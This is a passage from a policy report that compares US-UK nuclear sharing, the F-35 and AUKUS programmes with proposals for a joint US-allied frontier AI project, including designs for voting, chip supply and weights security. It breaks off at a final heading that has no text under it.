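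Lovett told Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948) that the British negotiators had arrived in Washington under orders not to ship "a single pound" of their uranium stockpile. The Americans argued that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production slowed. The British went home to consult and returned ready to agree. Under the *modus vivendi* of January 1948, the United States got all the Congo's uranium output for two years and most of the British stockpile. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, including its requirement for British consent to American use of the bomb. Britain received exchanges in nine agreed areas of research, on terms Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor".

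Attlee tried to recover at least a right to be consulted. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked for this in writing, but Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it (Jessup, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*). Truman's advisers then had him correct the spoken promise, and the final communiqué said only that he wished to keep the prime minister informed.

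Britain had more success with its territory. By the early 1950s American bombers were using British airfields, which made Britain a likely target. Churchill argued that this entitled Britain to a strong voice in any atomic attack, according to the *Memorandum by Senator Brien McMahon to the President*. In 1951 and 1952 the two governments agreed to decide jointly on any use of the bases in an emergency. This gave Britain a say over American operations from British soil, but not over bombers that took off from elsewhere.

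### From a British bomb to the 1958 agreement

A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. Two years later the Americans offered to reserve some of their own bombs for British use if Britain cut back its programme. Britain would have had weapons sooner under this offer, but most of them would have stayed in North America. Britain refused, arguing that a first-class power could not depend on others for such a weapon.

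Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia in October 1952, but proving it could build one independently was not enough to restore American cooperation. Four weeks later the United States tested a thermonuclear device, the basis of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the congressional committee on atomic energy saw little to gain from British knowledge. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the McMahon Act was a disgraceful way to treat Britain. Congress loosened the act a little in 1954, but when Eisenhower offered Britain submarine reactor technology in 1956, congressional opposition forced him to withdraw the offer.

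On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch badly shook Americans, who had taken their technical lead for granted. Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower within a week proposing that their countries pool resources, and flew to Washington later that month. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the act. On 8 November Britain carried out its first successful hydrogen bomb test.

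Congress passed the amendment in June 1958. It allowed the United States to exchange weapon designs only with countries that had already made substantial progress of their own, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July.

Their weapon designers met the following month for the first time in twelve years. The Americans described nine of their bombs and the British seven, and the Americans acknowledged in a report to Congress that some of the British advances would be useful. Britain soon adapted an American warhead that was lighter than its own and used much less nuclear material. A British bomb with the new warhead cost about £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the previous version. The agreement also let Britain buy a complete submarine reactor with ten years' fuel. After an amendment in 1959, Britain sent the United States about 5.4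 tonnes of plutonium over two decades and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a small amount of tritium, a gas that increases a warhead's power.

Under the agreement, each government decides, after consultation, what information the other needs, so Britain is not entitled to any particular secret. The agreement also did not restore the consent clause. British designers soon relied on American designs, materials and test sites. British tests in Nevada ended when President George H. W. Bush halted underground testing there in 1992.

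The agreement is still in force and no longer has an end date. The provision that lets the two governments transfer nuclear materials and equipment used to need renewal, usually every ten years. *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), published by IPFM, a group of experts on nuclear materials, reports that the amendment of July 2024 removed this time limit. In *USA* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the defence minister Pollard said the change took effect on 14 November 2024 and made the agreement "enduring in its entirety". Some members of Parliament had objected in a motion, *Mutual Defence Agreement* (UK Parliament, 2024), that permanence would remove the regular chance to review the agreement or let it expire. The agreement would not stop a future Congress from passing another McMahon Act, but legislators in both countries have at least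 been able to read its text, unlike in 1943.

### Whether the usual lessons hold

People usually conclude from this history that an ally's contribution earns it a place for as long as the leading country needs that contribution, and that an ally that loses its place can regain it by building the technology itself.

The first is roughly right about the war. The Americans listened when Britain was ahead, lost interest when they overtook it, and became more willing to cooperate when they wanted Chadwick and his colleagues. But the uranium case shows that being needed isn't enough. The United States needed the Congo's ore in 1947 more than it had ever needed British physicists, and still gave very little for it. Britain could not hold out for better terms because it needed American money and protection even more. An ally's return on a contribution therefore depends on what else it needs from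 the same partner, which is a warning to countries that supply chips or host data centres while relying on American military protection.

The second lesson depends on why the United States changed its mind in 1958. The British hydrogen bomb is only one of several explanations, and Eisenhower made his promise about two weeks before the successful British test. The strongest of the others is Sputnik, which made the Americans want help and weakened the case for secrecy, because there was less point in hiding from Britain what the Soviet Union seemed to know already. Eisenhower had also wanted to change the law for years, and both governments wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States had forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt. The United States was also negotiating to put missiles in Britain, within range of the Soviet Union.

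These explanations account for the timing better than the hydrogen bomb does, but not for why Britain got so much more than anyone else. The administration had asked Congress for freedom to cooperate with all its NATO allies. Canada had sat on the wartime committee, supplied uranium and faced the same Soviet threat, but it had no bomb and got a much narrower agreement. Sputnik seems to have made closer cooperation possible, but Britain got as much as it did because it had its own weapons.

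France's experience suggests that the ability to build a bomb is not enough either. France tested one in 1960 but never obtained an agreement of similar scope. Britain also had wartime colleagues in the American laboratories and an American president who felt Britain had been wronged. So the second lesson holds only in a weaker form. An independent programme puts an ally in a good position if the leading country's attitude changes. Britain waited more than eleven years after the McMahon Act for that change, and paid for two generations of weapons in the meantime.

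### How far the comparison applies to AI

The largest difference between the bomb and frontier AI is who owns the technology. The American government paid for the bomb, owned the factories and was the only customer, so no American company lost a foreign sale when Congress stopped sharing in 1946. Leicht expects private companies, with government support, to drive most progress in AI, and those companies want revenue from allies. Britain could not buy the use of a bomb in 1946, but a British hospital can subscribe to a frontier model today. These commercial ties make a long and complete cut-off much less likely. The June 2026 order, which also hurt American customers, lasted less than three weeks.

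Private ownership also makes a bargain like the Quebec Agreement harder to carry out. Roosevelt could order his officials to share what they knew, and Groves, though reluctant, had to let the British scientists in. A president has no such control over an AI company, which might hire an ally's researchers and still refuse their government a vote.

The comparison with the atomic bomb would be closer if Washington took control of the leading AI laboratories or treated their best models mainly as weapons. Leicht thinks close allies should remember how hard Britain and others had to work for nuclear sharing, and what Americans may have learned from it. Access to the most capable cyber models already resembles the nuclear case more than ordinary subscriptions do, because the government has security reasons to restrict it and the companies lose relatively few sales as a result.

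An independent AI programme may also give an ally less to bargain with than Britain's bomb programme did. A bomb built to a 1952 design could still destroy a city in 1958, so Britain had something to offer even while it was years behind. A frontier model can lose much of its advantage within a year. An ally building its own would have to keep up with the frontier for as long as it waited for the Americans to change their attitude, and might have little that interested them when they did.

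Espionage may be an even bigger obstacle now. Fuchs gave Moscow a design, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. A spy who copied a model's weights would hand over a finished model. An ally avoids this objection if it only uses the model over the internet. To help build the model, its staff will need much closer access to the weights, and American officials will have good reason to ask who vetted them.

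## The F-35 fighter and the AUKUS technology pact

Britain's nuclear agreement of 1958 grew out of a wartime partnership that few other allies could repeat. Since then, the United States has brought allies into other military programmes on formal terms. Eight countries helped pay to develop the F-35 fighter before the aircraft existed. Australia and Britain changed their laws to make sharing technology easier under AUKUS, their pact with the United States. Both programmes are relevant to proposals for allies to develop AI jointly. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) explores an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train frontier models.

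### What the F-35 partners paid for

The American company Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a stealth fighter, for three US armed services and a growing number of foreign buyers. In the early 2000s the Pentagon offered allies three levels of partnership in developing the jet. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *Joint Strike Fighter Attracts More Partners* (2002) said the highest level was for "highly active partners". Britain was the only country at that level and contributed $2 billion. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million to join at the second level. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway joined at the third for between $125 million and $175 million each.

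These promises came to about $4.5 billion. Development eventually cost more than $50 billion, and the partners did not have to share the overruns, so they paid less than a tenth of the total.

Britain had the most influence on the design because it joined in 1995, before the Pentagon had chosen a manufacturer. It wanted to replace its Harrier jump jets with an aircraft that could land vertically on a ship. The US Marine Corps wanted the same, and one of the F-35's three versions can land this way. A partner asking for something no American service needed would probably have had less success. Third-level partners each got one post in the American programme office and could do little more than study how the aircraft would suit their own forces.

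The partners' companies could compete for factory work, but the programme did not guarantee them a share proportional to what their governments had paid. Norway, Denmark and Turkey complained early on that they were getting too little work. British companies did best, with about 15% of the value of each aircraft, including the rear fuselage and the fan used for vertical landing. If Lockheed Martin builds 3,000 aircraft at roughly $80 million each, the British share will be worth about $36 billion in sales. Britain might have won some of this work without paying, since Rolls-Royce already knew more about vertical landing than almost anyone else.

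Partners also got places in the production queue ahead of later foreign customers. By the end of 2024, nineteen governments had agreed to buy the aircraft, seven of them partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). But this advantage was limited. Israel, which was not a partner, had F-35s at home in December 2016, while Britain's first aircraft did not arrive there until June 2018, partly because Britain had kept them in the United States for testing and training.

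### The software that no partner received

The F-35 runs about eight million lines of code, which combine the data from its sensors, help fly it and control its weapons. Foreign air forces get the finished software but not the source code, which engineers would need to change how it works. In 2009 a Pentagon official confirmed that this applied to every partner, including Britain. An air force that wants to add a new missile therefore has to ask the American-led programme to schedule the work.

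Partners have more say over mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise particular radars and missiles. A Norwegian pilot near the Russian border needs different files from an Australian pilot over the South China Sea. Several partners prepare their own files at an American air base in Florida, where Britain and Australia share a laboratory. The partners choose what goes into the files, but they use American tools to prepare them.

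Some Europeans worried that Washington could disable their F-35s remotely, and in March 2025 the programme office denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. The denial is probably true, but Washington could seriously weaken an ally's fleet without one. The partners draw spare parts from a shared pool that the Pentagon manages. An air force cut off from parts and updates could keep flying for a while, but with fewer working aircraft each month and older information about the enemy. An ally that held a copy of an AI model's weights would be in a similar position if Washington cut it off.

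### Britain's threat to withdraw in 2006

By early 2006 Britain was designing two aircraft carriers around the F-35, and its officials were frustrated by how slowly the Americans released technical information. In March Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it got the technology to fly, maintain and upgrade them without depending on American permission each time. British officials called this "operational sovereignty".

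The threat had some force. Britain planned to buy up to 150 aircraft, and losing that order would have raised the price for the Marine Corps. But Britain had no good alternative, because no other fighter on the market could do the same job from its carriers. When Britain later considered fitting a carrier with catapults so that it could use a different version of the F-35, the estimated cost rose to about £2 billion and the government dropped the plan.

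In May 2006 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would have operational sovereignty over its F-35s. Drayson signed the production agreement in December, after receiving further assurances that the two governments did not publish. Britain secured its own chain of command and enough information to operate the aircraft. But three years later the United States refused to share the source code, which suggests that Britain's promised ability to upgrade the aircraft was narrowly limited.

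### Israel's special terms

Israel got more freedom to modify the F-35 than any of the countries that had shared the main development costs. It is allowed to install its own electronic warfare equipment, command software and weapons, and it has a dedicated aircraft for testing them. It can also do major maintenance at home. The United States let Israeli systems run alongside the main software, but did not give Israel the source code either.

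Money doesn't explain this, especially since American military aid pays for Israel's F-35s. American law requires the government to protect Israel's military advantage over its neighbours, and Israel has strong support in Congress. Israel also had its own advanced electronics to add. In 2018 it became the first country to announce that it had used the F-35 in combat, so the Americans could learn from its experience.

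These terms still depended on American approval. In 2005 the Pentagon suspended Israel's access to information about the programme because of its work on drones it had sold to China. Israel regained access after agreeing to consult the United States on such sales, and then tightened its export controls.

### Turkey's removal in 2019

Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. In 2017 it also agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the S-400's radar would collect data on how to detect F-35s flying nearby, and that Russian technicians would obtain that data. They warned Turkey repeatedly, then removed it from the F-35 programme in July 2019, days after the first S-400 parts arrived.

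Turkish pilots training in Arizona went home without their aircraft. Congress restricted the use of funds to deliver F-35s or related equipment to Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020). The US Air Force later bought eight aircraft that Lockheed Martin had built for Turkey.

Turkey's factory work did not give it enough leverage to stay in the F-35 program. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million finding new suppliers, while Turkey stood to lose about $9 billion in future orders. Lockheed Martin and its main suppliers kept buying some Turkish parts until replacements were ready, so Turkish companies were removed from the program more slowly than the Turkish air force was.

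The United States had a serious security reason for removing Turkey from the F-35 program, and Turkey had two years' warning. A partner that avoided Russian weapons faced much less risk of removal. But Turkey could not veto its removal, even though it had been a partner for seventeen years and had already paid for aircraft it never received.

### Building and flying an aircraft without controlling it

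The powers an ally gains from a joint programme depend on how it takes part. Industrial participation means its companies make some of the product. Operational use means its forces can use the finished product on their own orders. Control means it can change the product, keep it working without help, or decide who else may have it.

British companies work on every F-35, and British pilots fly the aircraft from British carriers under British command. But Britain also wants it to carry two more missiles, the European Meteor for air combat and the British Spear 3 for targets on the ground, and it cannot add them by itself. In 2025 British auditors reported that neither would be ready for use on the F-35 until the early 2030s, several years late. They blamed this partly on Lockheed Martin's performance and partly on Meteor's low priority in the wider programme. American pilots were also waiting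 for delayed software upgrades, so control over upgrades would not have solved everything, but Britain could at least have put its own missiles first.

Britain also had trouble controlling where its parts went. In September 2024 it suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel because of the war in Gaza. It made an exception for F-35 parts going into the shared pool, arguing that it could not keep them from Israel without disrupting every other country's aircraft. Britain could have stopped supplying the pool, but that would have hurt its allies and its own air force. A supplier to a joint AI project might face the same problem if its chips or data served all the members at once.

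### The AUKUS licence exemption

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first part will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second, Pillar II, covers advanced technologies including AI, autonomous vehicles, cyber operations and hypersonic missiles. American export law was an obstacle because, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, even a technical conversation between engineers from two allied companies may need a licence.

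In December 2023 Congress told the department to exempt Australia and Britain once their export controls were comparable to American ones and they had offered the United States a similar exemption. Australia had to change its law considerably, and its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act of 2024 made it a crime to pass controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit, much like the American "deemed export" rule. The act also restricted passing on technology that had already left the country. Britain issued a general licence that lets approved exporters send most military goods to the other two countries, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026).

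The American exemption took effect on 1 September 2024. To use it, organisations in Britain and Australia have to join a list of authorised users, though national government departments qualify automatically. In its final rule of December 2025, the State Department reported that more than 700 organisations had joined. It also checked three months of licence requests for the two countries and found that about 18% involved technology on its excluded list. It processed these requests in an average of 16.6 days.

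Some companies were less impressed. In September 2025, the British member of parliament Fred Thomas summarised what industry had told him: "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything" (Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS/ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears*, 2025). Both accounts can be true. The department counted requests, so a request for a routine spare part counted as much as one for a new sonar, and the most advanced projects are the most likely to involve something on the excluded list.

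That list, in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), covers many missile technologies, manufacturing know-how for jet engines, the F-22 fighter, nuclear weapons technology, and the design of crewed submarines. It also includes some classified equipment for intelligence and electronic warfare. No entry names AI, and the department dropped an earlier plan to exclude certain source code. Military AI software can therefore qualify, but an American company may still refuse to share it.

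The exemption also leaves the United States considerable control over what its partners do with American technology. Suppose an Australian company uses American technical data, received under the exemption, to build an underwater drone. It may send the drone to an authorised user in Britain without a licence, but it needs American approval to sell it to Japan. One public commenter on the rule argued that Canada should get the same treatment as Australia and Britain, and the department replied that Congress had not included Canada.

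### Trials of AI and autonomous systems

The three countries began testing AI together as early as April 2023, when they used a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles to search for military targets in England. According to the Pentagon's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, they exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. An ally that can retrain a partner's model has more control over it than a British F-35 squadron has over its aircraft's software, though the models in this trial were small ones for recognising targets.

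The most convincing example of joint development is a set of algorithms for finding submarines. Patrol aircraft drop floating sensors called sonobuoys, which pick up underwater sound, and operators have to find a submarine among the noise of waves, ships and whales. The algorithms analyse data from any of the three countries' sonobuoys. In July 2025 the countries used them on an Australian P-8A aircraft for the first time. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms help crews locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone.

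Other trials have mostly tested whether the three countries can use each other's equipment. In October 2024, operators in Australia controlled autonomous systems off the American coast, and operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay, Australia. In late 2025, more than 200 people tested around 30 technologies on Australia's east coast. In March 2026, the partners shared drone data through a common command hub on Salisbury Plain in England. They held another demonstration off Southern California in October (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*).

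### What reviewers made of it in 2026

The trials have put little new equipment into regular service. "We are not scaling these things yet", Air Marshal Tim Jones told British members of parliament in December 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs*. Thomas objected that recent exercises had used vehicles each country had developed separately, although the countries were supposed to work on them jointly under Pillar II. Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, replied that new technologies take a long time and do not lend themselves to a single flagship product.

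The House of Commons Defence Committee was harsher in April 2026. It called progress on Pillar II "inadequate" and said the work was "rapidly losing credibility", according to a summary of its *8th Report* (2026). It also wanted the government to pause plans for new members until the original three had something tangible to show. That would keep out Japan, Canada and South Korea, which governments had discussed as possible partners.

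On 30 May the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", to develop sensors, weapons and other equipment for underwater drones. They expect the first deliveries in 2027, and Britain has promised £150 million. John Healey, the British defence secretary, said that "for too long in AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little". Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm that advises arms exporters, pointed out that the project might still need the licences that the exemption was meant to remove, because the American list of technologies excluded from the exemption covers know-how for certain classified payloads for underwater drones. The ministers promised to narrow the list, but by 1 June the State Department had not published any change.

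The new project gives Pillar II a product and a date, which its critics had asked for. But a successful demonstration does not guarantee that anyone will buy the equipment. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (December 2026), published by the Australian defence institute ASPI, Bryce Barros proposes starting each project from a military problem the three countries share. He would then measure how long they take to put a solution into service, instead of counting trials.

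### Why AUKUS did not protect access to frontier models

Several years of work on military AI and new laws to protect American technology did not earn Britain and Australia reliable access to commercial models, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. The ITAR exemption covers weapons technology under the State Department's rules, while the order came from the Commerce Department. Commerce had removed many of its own licence requirements for the two countries in 2024, but its letter to Anthropic exempted neither.

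Britain and the United States set up a partnership on defence AI and autonomous systems in September, but military and commercial AI remained separate. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported on 23 September that the partnership would bring together teams from the two defence ministries to work on systems their forces could use together. The White House's request to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute became public the next day.

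## Proposals for a joint American and allied AI project

AUKUS gave Britain and Australia a part in building small military models, but no influence over the general-purpose models that American companies sell. Several writers have proposed that allies help develop frontier models, which Washington has never offered. To make their case, the writers had to work out who would pay, who would guard the weights and who would make decisions. American and allied interests differ most on these points.

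### Belfield's partnership

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2024 that if spending keeps growing as it has, the data centres for a single frontier training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Only a few companies could pay that, and they would risk their survival by doing so. Belfield therefore proposed that governments and companies build the data centres together. The member countries would be the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies might include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

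The members would first agree on a pilot and promise to buy a large batch of next-generation AI chips before they are made, because companies have already ordered the current generation. They would use the new chips to train one model, testing it before, during and after training. If the pilot succeeded, they would buy the following generation for a larger cluster and sell the old chips to approved companies and agencies in member countries. Every year or two they would decide whether to buy again, so no government would have to commit the whole sum at the start.

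Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps to nobody else. Private developers could still train models, but without those chips they would have to join the project or train smaller models.

The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. At many government sites, vetting covers a person's finances, drug use and sex life, and employees need permission to travel abroad. Some sites admit only citizens. That rule would prevent engineers from allies such as South Korea and the Netherlands from helping to build the model unless the members agreed on an exception.

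The United States would get the first and fullest access to the finished model. People in other member countries could use it over the internet, or licensed bodies there could receive the weights, adapt the model and run it themselves under inspection, much as power stations receive uranium fuel from a central plant. Having the weights would give an ally far more independence than access over the internet.

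Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting the other members, since a vote could end in deadlock or with the US outvoted. Allies could negotiate terms before joining. Once in, they could raise objections or leave. As with the F-35's partner levels, a larger contribution might get an ally better access but would not give it control.

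### What Washington would gain

The most obvious attraction of a joint project is sharing the cost. Several governments could each borrow part of the money, and companies and investors would add more. Belfield compares the cost with $400 billion for the F-35's initial research and development, but that figure is closer to the price of buying the whole American fleet. The allies' share of the F-35's development was a little under a tenth. If they paid a tenth of a $300 billion data centre project, they would pay $30 billion, more than six times what all the F-35 partners together promised.

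Allies would also bring chipmaking, skilled researchers and, in Canada, France and Scandinavia, plentiful electricity. Belfield thinks their presence would improve decisions too, because American officials would have to explain their evidence to partners who could leave the project. It might also give China less reason to fear a surprise American attack, and so less reason to strike first, because the United States would find it hard to hide a plan to attack with a new AI system from half a dozen allies.

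Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a purely US government project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the low ranking for feasibility has held up well.

### Other designs

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He expected American laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

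Aschenbrenner also wanted a close alliance of democracies, perhaps modelled on the Quebec Agreement. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other allies would contribute their industry. The agreement is an odd model for attracting Britain, which lost access to American atomic research three years after signing it. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by late May 2026 there had been no merger, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coalition, though the forecast still has time to come true.

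The Intelsat satellite organisation is a more encouraging precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 to own a worldwide communications system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on budgets, contracts or launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5%, so the United States could proceed without Europe but still needed the support of other allies.

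Members also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. The United States had promised to renegotiate the terms later, and in 1973 a permanent agreement capped its vote at 40%. But Washington had set out to share the system before its allies applied much pressure, mainly because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Armed forces built separate satellite systems, so the Pentagon gave up little. Frontier AI is harder to split into civilian and military systems, because the same model can write a hospital's software and attack a power grid.

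Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts Intelsat's rules into a draft treaty. Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

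The second of these conditions, that six of the nine founders must agree, is the main check on American control. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23%, and the vote count excluded their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, just over two-thirds. It would then need other countries' support only because of the six-founder condition. MacAskill's summary includes that condition but the draft treaty text omits it, so an ally negotiating such a treaty should make sure it is restored.

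In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025), who both worked on technology in the Biden White House, propose a much narrower deal, limited to the US government and American companies. The government would help the companies with electricity, visas for foreign talent and protection from spies, and the companies would help its security agencies use AI. The article gives democratic partners a role in setting standards but none in development. It also warns against training advanced models abroad, because an unhappy host could punish Washington "with the flick of a switch".

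*Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025), by a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, is friendlier to allies but also limits cooperation mainly to regulation, standards and the spread of open American models. Even officials who value allies may not want to build frontier models with them.

| | Allied partnership | Coalition of democracies | Intelsat for AGI | Grand bargain |
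|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, democratic allies and companies | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democratic allies | Nine founding countries, with others able to buy in | US government and American companies |
| Funding | Governments, companies and investors | Largely Congress | Members, in proportion to their shares | Mostly companies |
| Chips | Bought in advance, later reserved for the project | Every available chip, in American data centres | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries | Companies buy their own |
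| Security | American agencies guard the sites and vet staff | Extreme vetting and constant monitoring | Encrypted weights, split among the founders | Government help for companies |
| Decisions | United States, after consultation | American leadership, perhaps with mutual consent to use against others | Weighted votes, with a higher bar for major decisions | US government and companies |
| Allies' access | After the United States, online or through licensed copies | Not specified | Online use, a share of profits and the right to buy advanced chips | No promise |

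### What the US government has considered

The Biden administration came closest to adopting joint development as policy. In October 2024, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* told the government to invest in "the co-development and co-deployment of AI capabilities" with selected allies. The Defense Department had 150 days to study whether this was feasible. It had to list suitable countries, project ideas, ways to test jointly built systems, and existing agreements to build on.

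This provision was in a part of the memorandum about using AI for national security, so it probably meant military and intelligence systems more than a shared frontier model. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* reads it as reassurance that allies would benefit from the American strategy. The study was due on 23 March 2025, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. Biden had left office two months earlier, and it is not publicly known whether the department finished the study.

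The provision formally stayed in place for more than a year after the change of administration. Buchanan and Collins noted in late 2025 that Trump had not repealed the memorandum but had made little progress on it. In June 2026, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced it. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an expert commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, also treats NSPM-11 as the replacement. NSPM-11 directs American security agencies to exchange data and models with one another, but its public text has no provision for developing AI with allies. A classified annex, due within 90 days, might contain one.

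Other official plans have been national. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission combines 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform. An essay in the Hamiltonian Journal proposes expanding it into a partnership with industry to build AGI, but this too would be an American project.

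### Inputs that money can buy

The argument for joint development has four premises: allies hold inputs the United States needs, a larger coalition would stay further ahead of China, a longer lead would leave more time for safety work, and shared control would make it harder for one state to dominate the rest.

The first premise is true, but American companies already buy most of these inputs. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips without Taiwan getting a vote, and researchers move to California for the salaries. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study that found 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad, and they want Washington to keep attracting such people with visas. They also note that private investors have so far provided enough capital for AI, which weakens Belfield's argument about sharing costs.

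Some commitments are harder to buy from a company because they depend on its government. Only the Dutch government can promise that ASML will keep refusing Chinese customers, and in a shortage TSMC might need its government's backing to put American orders first. MacAskill counts such commitments among Washington's reasons to join. But the United States has already obtained Dutch export restrictions through diplomatic pressure, without giving the Netherlands any say over frontier models. Allies would probably have to make a joint offer to get more in return. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies agree on terms before approaching Washington.

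### More members and a longer lead

Pooling chips and researchers should let a joint project train larger models sooner. MacAskill imagines training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. But American laboratories already use most of the chips that allied factories help to make, so much of that gain would come from merging those laboratories, which Washington could do without inviting other countries.

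Adding members also adds people who could leak and governments that could delay a decision. In an example with invented numbers, the United States alone would be 12 months ahead of China, with a 10% chance that spies steal its model and wipe out the lead, so its expected lead is 10.8 months. Allied contributions save three months and joint approvals add a month of delay, so the coalition would be 14 months ahead if nobody stole the model. Its expected lead would be shorter than that of the United States alone if its risk of theft rose above about 23%.

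Belfield would put American agencies in charge of security, which would limit the added risk but also limit how closely allied staff could work on the model. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders part of the key, so that unlocking them would take at least six founders. This would protect a stored copy better than one in use, because a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

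Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single Western project might be harder to steal from, but would attract more serious attacks and could prompt China to merge its own laboratories. The West's lead might then stay the same or even shrink.

### How the project would spend its lead

A developer that is only a few weeks ahead may release a model with ambiguous safety results because it would lose first place by waiting. With a year's lead, it could spend three months finding out what had gone wrong. Aschenbrenner wants the government project to be able to "spend some of our lead" in this way, and MacAskill thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable once AI begins to accelerate its own development.

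But a lead over China would not force the project to pause. Leaders who had persuaded several parliaments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China would find it hard to justify pausing. Forethought's 2024 note makes a similar point, and adds that competing companies sometimes push each other towards safety by examining each other's models and publishing safety research, a pressure that a single project would lose.

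The agreement could specify in advance when development must pause, for example whenever a model fails a named test. MacAskill's draft partly does this. It requires a supermajority to adopt a policy tying further development to safety conditions, but it does not list starting a training run among the major decisions. If the policy were vague, the United States could use its own majority to start the next run.

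### Shared control and the companies

Shared control is meant to protect allies from American dominance and to protect Americans from their own government. MacAskill argues that each member would demand checks because it feared the others, and that the typical democratic leader is unlikely to want a dictatorship. This argument supports MacAskill's voting rules much better than it supports Belfield's partnership, in which Washington would make the decisions.

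The companies that now control the models have little reason to hand them over. Belfield expects them to oppose a state-run project that excluded them from frontier AI, and points out that executives hold much of their wealth in shares. Buying the companies out would cost trillions of dollars. Belfield would instead let them profit from the project and use the supply of chips to persuade them to join, but Nvidia would then have to turn away some of its best customers.

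A joint project could offer companies larger training runs, faster permits and better protection from spies. But they would probably prefer Buchanan and Collins's bargain, which would help them get permits and guard against spies while letting them keep their models. Companies might give up control if they expected to lose it anyway. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let the White House influence who could use their new models, which shows that pressure can work, although it gave more control to Washington and none to allies.

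A merger would also remove the rivals that now limit each company's power. Forethought's 2024 note calls this the greatest danger and raises the question of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become powerful enough. Votes alone wouldn't stop it, so MacAskill wants half of the computing power to be outside the United States and every founder to have a kill switch. Allies could then respond if Washington seized the project's American data centres.

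### The minimum for a real seat

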